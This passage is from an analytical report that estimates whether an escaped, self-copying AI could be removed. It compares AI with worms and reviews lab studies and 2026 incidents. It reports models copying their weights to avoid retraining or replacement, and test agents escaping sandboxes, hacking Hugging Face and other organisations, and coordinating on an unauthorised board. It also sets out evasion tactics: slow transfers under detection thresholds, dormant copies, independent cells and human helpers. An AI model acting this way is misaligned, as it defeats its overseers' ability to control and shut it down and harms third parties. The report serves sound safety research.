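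Guan and colleagues write that disabling some of the infected machines would not stop the worm, because the surviving copies could redistribute the work and reinfect cleaned machines. This follows from the worm's design, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody tried to clean the network during the runs. In terms of the epidemic model, they measured spreading with a cleaning rate of zero, so the results can't show whether the worm would stay above the epidemic threshold once people started removing copies.

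### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, though their ability to do so had risen steeply. Other researchers have looked for such attempts in situations that give a model some reason to copy itself.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 21 versions of models from 2024 and 2025 at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They told each model that it was running as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and that its main task was to keep the service available. The instructions did not mention copying. An automatic process then kept shutting down running instances of the service, including any new ones the model started in the same installation. To solve the problem, the model had to set up a separate installation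 that the process did not touch.

Eighteen of the 21 versions started another instance in some runs, but only seven ever set up the separate installation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of its runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent. Versions that reason at length before acting set it up less often than their counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped to 40 percent with extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, never did it. All the rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests only ten runs per model. With so few runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true rate without extended reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent.

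Liu and colleagues read too much into their results when they call the separate installation an escape and the models' choices survival strategies. The researchers had asked for uninterrupted service, and a human administrator with the same instructions might well have started a second installation. All the copies also stayed within one cluster, whose operator could have deleted them. The more worrying finding is that Gemini 2.5 Flash started an excessive number of instances (more than three) in 80 percent of its runs, though it made the separate installation in only 20 percent. Such a system could leave a large number of copies to clean up without any intent to escape.

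In a 2024 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus its own reason to leave by training it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In tests, the model then took its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

Models almost never tried to copy themselves in ordinary tests, but in some situations that researchers had built to provoke the behaviour, they tried more than half the time. The laboratory studies did not measure how often models meet such situations in practice, so their results alone cannot be used to estimate how often models would try to copy themselves outside the laboratory.

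The safety rules at Anthropic and OpenAI now put less weight on a model's ability to copy itself. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version no longer lists it as one. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way out through a server that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions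 to their test exercises and broke in to look for them. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

According to the Washington Examiner (2026), an investigation by the AI research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed. The agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run its public service, and downloaded four private collections of code.

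The agents reached the internet on 8 July. According to Hugging Face's dates in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action took place on 9 July, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and their access ended on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion.

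OpenAI did not yet know that the system was its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. Hugging Face had cut the agents off but could not shut them down. OpenAI could, but for a week after the break-in ended it did not know it needed to.

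The time to discovery and containment depends on when one starts counting. The table gives the number of days from three possible starting points.

| Counting from | Hugging Face cut off access, 13 July | OpenAI made the connection, 20 July | OpenAI reported the model family shut down, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forbidden internet access, 26 May | 48 days | 55 days | 58 days |
| Internet access that led to the attack, 8 July | 5 days | 12 days | 15 days |
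| Entry into Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | 2 days | 9 days | 12 days |

The first row counts from an earlier episode, in which agents in other test and training runs got online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting that day's activity on Hugging Face's platform to the July attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some people at the company had seen this early warning. An internal team noticed the forbidden internet access around the time it happened. On 27 June an alert led staff to a security test whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. So the delay came more from failing to understand what the activity meant than from failing to notice the agents.

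OpenAI also cleaned up once and saw the problem return. On 5 July it took the compromised package server offline, and had a rebuilt one running early the next day. Within two days, agents reached the internet through the new server by a different route, and some of them started a new message board later the same day. Those agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. On 19 July, agents from another model regained administrator access using secret keys that earlier agents had left in stored files. Factory worms come back in a similar way, but from programs that are still running rather than from leftover keys and files.

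Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the security test. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and reported three days later that all work with the research model's family had ended. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On 29 July its staff, who were searching the company's own computers, found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic.

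The models ran on those computers throughout. The agents took over machines elsewhere, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, but they used these to pass on commands and store files. There is no known copy of either model outside OpenAI. Stopping the models there therefore stopped the agents everywhere, much as seizing a central server cuts off a botnet. Other companies still had to replace stolen login details and check for changes the agents had made. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models on its platform.

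Outsiders can check only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The description of the later shutdown comes from OpenAI, as does the claim that monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but its staff also received alerts in June and let the tests continue.

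### The breaches at Anthropic and Meta

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta announced in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the first breach. It may have discovered the breaches earlier, so the delay before disclosure is an upper limit on the time to discovery.

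In one of the Anthropic cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use, and the package ran on 15 systems. This came closer to a traditional escape than anything in the OpenAI incident, because code written by a model was running on strangers' computers. But the package was an ordinary program and contained no copy of the model. No copy of a Claude model is known to be outside Anthropic's control as a result of these tests.

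In an earlier case, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found and exploited real flaws and got out of its test environment. Air and colleagues note that it did not move any weights or copy itself.

### What the incidents add to a base rate

Unlike the worm record, these incidents are evidence about the probability of escape, P(E). Three large developers have reported that their agents reached other people's systems without permission in 2026. Such escapes are not rare enough to ignore, but their rate is unknown because nobody has published how many tests the companies ran. The count is probably too low, since Anthropic and Meta came forward only after Hugging Face had disclosed an attack, and OpenAI learned of its own part in that attack largely because the victim had been investigating too.

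At least three developers have had recorded cases of AI agents escaping in the sense of acting outside their permitted limits. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of their test environment and acted on the internet, though the models stayed on the company's machines. There is no recorded real incident of a model escaping in the sense that a working copy runs where its developer can't switch it off.

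None of the three companies had to remove a model from a computer outside the company's control, so it would be wrong to count their cases as successes in removing an escaped AI. Counting them that way, and assuming that all three companies fully contained their agents, would give a failure rate between 0 and 54 percent by the method used for the ten programs. That range is wide, but it would still be mildly and wrongly reassuring. The companies had to notice the problem and turn off their own systems. Their cases are evidence of how fast a developer does that, and the one case with published dates suggests days to weeks.

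There are still no AI cases from which to estimate P(F | E and S), the factor that the worm comparison is meant to supply. The estimate therefore stays at its prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 99.8 percent. The laboratory tests do not narrow this interval, because nobody in them was trying to remove the copies.

The tests suggest that the first case might be a worm that somebody builds on an open-weight model and releases. The models that copied themselves in the laboratory were open-weight and small enough to run on one or two GPUs, and in each experiment people had instructed them to spread. A rogue version of a leading company's model would first have to obtain its own weights, and Air and colleagues expect that it would then need much more hardware. Somebody releasing a worm built on a published model would face neither obstacle, and no developer could switch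 the worm off.

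## Where the comparison between worms and AI holds and where it fails

There are no cases of runaway AI to study, so an estimate of how often removal would fail has to start from worms and be adjusted for each way an AI differs from them. The best-supported difference is that an AI needs a much bigger computer, which favours the defenders.

### File size and hardware

Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in 2003, was a few hundred bytes long. The smallest model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Transferring them over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes a little over seven minutes.

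The largest published models are much bigger. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 GB. The table uses the same connection speed and takes the memory sizes of common GPUs from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

| Program | Size | Time to copy | Hardware needed to run it |
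|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | A few hundred bytes | Microseconds | An ordinary server |
| 27 billion parameters, half a byte each | 13.5 GB | Under 2 minutes | A 16 GB desktop graphics card, with little to spare |
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
| A top open-weight model | About 1,000 GB | Over 2 hours | Six 192 GB GPUs |

File size alone lowers the estimate only slightly. A seven-minute transfer is short compared with the 30 to 60 minutes that a full replication took in the tests. Defenders could watch for large outgoing transfers, but a program could send the 54 GB over ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. That needs only half a megabit a second, less than a typical video call. A worm built on a published model could also download the weights after it arrived.

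The hardware requirement matters more. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with 80 GB of memory or more. If 60 percent have enough memory and a typical server holds eight, about 1.3 million servers could run the 27-billion-parameter model. Conficker's sinkholes recorded about 6 million addresses, so a worm that took every one of these servers would probably still have fewer machines than Conficker did. It would not take them all, and if one in 1,000 were both reachable and badly defended, it would have about 1,300 possible hosts. The 60 percent and the one in 1,000 are guesses, and the true number of possible hosts could easily be ten times higher or lower.

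Scarce hosts also make it harder for an infection to sustain itself. The earlier figure of 14 new copies in ten days holds only if every target can run the model. If only 7 percent could, a copy attacking at random would produce one new copy on average, and below that share the worm would die out. A worm that checked for a GPU before attacking would waste fewer attempts and could survive with a smaller share of suitable targets.

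The worm that Guan and colleagues designed gets around the shortage of GPUs by letting copies on weaker machines send their queries to copies on machines that have them. The researchers argue that the worm has no single point of control, since several infected machines can do the reasoning. But the GPU machines resemble the hubs in the epidemic models, and defenders would know their locations much better than those of the internet's other hubs.

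Barnett writes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes the chips easier to track. He also warns that smuggled chips may leave no records and that the number in smaller countries is growing fast. He is writing about governments that want to stop dangerous training, but defenders could use the same records to find where an escaped model could run. The records would not cover every such machine, because proposals for monitoring AI hardware generally leave out consumer equipment. The 27-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming PC at half a byte per parameter, though compressing a model that much usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

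Hardware requirements therefore make removal more likely to succeed, by a lot for a model that needs six large GPUs and by much less for one that needs a single graphics card. This advantage is shrinking. In the 2026 tests, a model that fits on one GPU copied itself more often than the leading models of 2025 installed a copy of another model.

### How hard people would try

Old worms survive partly because nobody bothers to remove them, as with many of the remaining Conficker infections. A dangerous AI would get more attention. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), the office of US congressman Ted Lieu called for new controls 17 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

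Removal can be much faster when defenders put in more effort. At Conficker's median decline of 0.9 percent a week, 1,300 infected servers would take about 800 weeks (ln 1,300 / 0.009), or 15 years, to fall to one. In the Dutch trial, quarantine cleared 92 percent of Mirai infections in 14 days. If defenders could clear that share of the remaining infections every 14 days, 1,300 would fall to one in about 40 days.

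The 40-day figure is optimistic for an AI, because restarting a device removes Mirai but would not remove an AI stored on its disk. The owners in the trial also had no reason to keep their infections, whereas some people might want to keep an AI running.

Attention can also fade, as it did once Conficker turned out to do little. Barnett notes that some self-replicating AI systems might spread widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm. Such an AI would probably be left on many machines. More effort should make it easier to neutralise an AI that people know is dangerous, but it helps much less with eradicating one, since a single owner unwilling to remove it is enough to keep a copy running.

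Defenders also have to agree quickly. Some national registries would not block Conficker's domain names without a court order, and a rogue AI could spread to as many countries as Conficker did. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend rapid, flexible containment measures and cross-border coordination. Governments would need to arrange both before an emergency.

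### Changing methods and resisting removal

The number of Conficker infections took about a year and a half to halve, even though an abandoned worm cannot change. An AI could look for another way in whenever defenders closed one, and the Toronto worm could already exploit newly published flaws.

Whether such a worm would last depends on how often it finds a new way in and how fast defenders respond. Suppose that the number of copies grows at a rate *a* for *u* days after each discovery, until defenders install a patch, and then shrinks at a rate *b* until the next discovery. Over a cycle of *T* days,

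ln(copies at the end / copies at the start) = *au* − *b*(*T* − *u*)

A worm persists if its copies grow more before defenders patch each hole than they shrink before it finds the next one. If the copies grow at a daily rate *a* for *u* days and then shrink at a daily rate *b*, the time *T* between new ways in must be shorter than *u*(1 + *a*/*b*). In an invented example, the copies grow by 10 percent a day for five days and then shrink by 3 percent a day. The worm loses about 22 percent of its copies per cycle if it finds a new way in every 30 days, and gains about 42 percent if it finds one every 10 days. It breaks even at about 22 days. If defenders patched in two days instead of five, the worm would have to find a new way in about every nine days to persist.

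This is a strong reason to raise the estimate, since Conficker's authors needed only one such change, version B, to get around the original patch. Patching still helps, because it determines *u*. The worm tested at Toronto got its information about the newest flaws from public advisories, which defenders can read on the same day.

Copies of one AI model also share its weaknesses, so they might all fall for the same trick. CrowdStrike's trick against Sality worked on the whole network because every copy followed the same protocol. But copies of an AI might notice a trick and warn one another, which Sality's copies could not do.

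Some evidence suggests that models act against their own removal. In one trial in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), researchers gave an AI system a file saying that they would shut it down permanently and replace it with a new version. The system copied itself completely onto another device without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers when told they would be replaced.

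The fact that a model copied itself once before a shutdown does not show that it could survive people searching for it. The Toronto worm is also weak evidence on that question, because its makers deliberately gave it no way to hide its activity. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

### METR's rogue replication analysis

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. According to Barnett, who draws on the analysis, such systems might obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Unlike a worm, such an agent need not break into computers, because it could pay for them.

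Suppose renting one suitable GPU costs $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. A copy that earns less than that, on average, runs out of money. A copy that earns $35,000 a year can pay for itself and a second copy, so the ratio of income to cost works much like the ratio of spreading to cleaning in the epidemic models. RepliBench suggests that models are already fairly good at the separate tasks of getting money and computing power. But the company renting out the machine has payment records and can switch it off. An agent that used stolen machines would avoid the rent, but it would again be an intruder, like a worm.

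A large population of agents could also split into independent cells, so that finding one would not lead defenders to the others. If there are 100 cells and defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. They would still find 95 on average, which might be enough to end the serious harm but would not eradicate the agents. The calculation assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently. A weakness common to all the cells would make finding every one much more likely.

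An AI could use money and persuasion to get human helpers. Barnett cites a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, which found that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies, though believing a claim is very different from agreeing to hide a server. Criminals already run malware for profit and would need little convincing. But police could arrest the helpers, just as they arrested the operator of the Kelihos botnet, so an AI that relied on a few helpers might be easier to stop than one that relied on none.

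An AI could also lie dormant. A 54 GB file of model weights fits on a USB stick, and a plant that watched its network for a few weeks after a cleanup would not detect a copy that wasn't running. Defenders who knew the weights could search disks for a matching file, but retraining the model slightly would change the file. However, a person or another running program would have to start the dormant copy again.

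Later writers have mostly adopted METR's threat model without testing it against defenders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. That is too strong, because each shutdown still removes the copy on that server, and the population shrinks if defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to companies that use AI agents. In its scenario, copies keep running after a company believes it has decommissioned them, and nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere. The copies' actions can still be traced to the company that deployed them.

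Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication lower priority, but they could still think that replicating agents would be hard to remove completely, because replication by itself may not be very harmful.

### Published weights

Published weights are the closest match in AI to worm code that nobody can recall. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot delete their copies. Barnett rates both training a dangerous model and releasing it as "almost impossible" to reverse.

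Training produces copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even if a developer deleted all of them, it could not prove to a rival government that it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks authorities might be able to intervene if only a small group had received the weights, though they would struggle to confirm that nobody in the group had passed them on.

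A stored copy of a worm or a model does no harm until somebody runs it. Patches made the stored copies of the Morris worm largely harmless, but no single patch would do the same for a model, because a model doesn't depend on one flaw. A model does need suitable hardware to run, so defenders could try to control the hardware instead. Barnett thinks this would be much harder than controlling training, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs and running it takes only a few.

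For published weights, the harm at any moment depends on how often people start harmful copies and how long each one lasts:

harmful systems running = launches per month × average lifetime in months

If people launch ten runaway copies of a model a month and defenders stop each within half a month on average, about five are running at any time. Halving the average lifetime halves that number, but the number reaches zero only if the launches stop. Mirai has followed this pattern since its source code became public. Under the strictest tests applied to worms, such a model would count as irrecoverable even if the harm stayed small.

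The danger of a stored model can also change after its release. Guan and colleagues note that earlier evaluations had judged models small enough to run on a single GPU too weak to pose a serious threat of hacking or replication. Their worm did much better because its harness gave the model technical information it lacked and kept track of what it had discovered. Someone could build a similar harness for a model that had been stored for two years, though some of the flaws it could exploit would have been fixed by then.

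### Global options against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considered only measures that could have worldwide reach and that one government might take alone at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and software that hunts the AI.

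A nuclear warhead detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic parts. Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces it to a tenth, and data centres may be at least as well protected.

The strongest part of the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovers. Other nuclear powers would probably take this for a first strike. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the computers, though that could still deprive the AI of electricity. But if the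 AI could restore itself from backups, people would have destroyed systems they needed to fight it. Vermeer thinks this option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would be better wherever defenders knew which ones to target.

The companies that carry most long-distance internet traffic could make nearly the whole internet unreachable by withdrawing the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Almost all of these companies would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States.

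Another route is to shut down the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers shut down, stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI that used numerical addresses directly would be little affected.

Defenders could also disconnect the physical sites where networks meet. There are more than 1,000, but Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, together with key groups of undersea cables, could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Private links and satellites would remain, and a highly capable AI might find other routes.

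An internet shutdown would contain an AI without removing any copy of it, and defenders would then have to coordinate the removal without the internet, much as sites that shut off their mail during the 1988 Morris worm missed the fixes sent by email. A shutdown would also cut WannaCry's copies off from the web address that keeps them dormant, so infected networks would have to deal with that worm too.

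Vermeer describes two kinds of program that would spread from machine to machine as the AI does. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power so that the AI had less, and a "hunter/killer" would find and delete copies of the AI. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they do not exist yet. They would also have to break into machines that the AI might be defending, whereas police deleted Retadup and PlugX by sending commands that the malware carried out.

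A hunter would also need enough freedom to beat the runaway AI, but more freedom would make the hunter harder for people to control. Vermeer suggests that greater computing power might make up for tighter limits on the hunter, because it could use whole data centres while the runaway AI had to scavenge.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective solution to a runaway AI. His conclusion applies to an extreme case, in which the AI can survive without human maintainers and governments have not prepared. He deliberately left out isolating networks and cutting power to particular data centres, the methods most like those that have worked against malware, so his analysis is weak evidence that they would fail. He also suggests that planning with other countries in advance would open up options that no government could carry out alone.

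### Whether AI-assisted defence shifts the balance

Defenders can use AI too, and Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and patch flaws on a network before an attacker can use them. In the cycle of discoveries and patches, faster patching shortens *u*, so the worm must find new ways in more often. Defenders also have the owners' permission to work on most machines, and far more computing power than an escaped AI is likely to have at first. The blog post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an optimistic view in which AIs that share human goals could fight as hard for control as rogue ones, so the larger side should win.

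The post's author doubts this. Defenders might win only after a terribly damaging conflict, and the optimistic view assumes that people will have AIs they can trust completely. The author would prefer restraint in making AI more powerful. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a security test, so a defensive AI with broad access to other people's computers could itself become the problem.

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if somebody installs the patches, and many factories and home users are slow to do so. An AI that finds flaws in minutes would help attackers break into these machines immediately, possibly months before the owners patch them. AI-assisted defence therefore looks most promising in large data centres, which have staff to install patches quickly and hold most of the hardware an escaped model would need. Nobody has yet published a test in which AI defenders tried to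 remove a self-copying AI from a network, so how far AI-assisted defence lowers the estimate is a guess.
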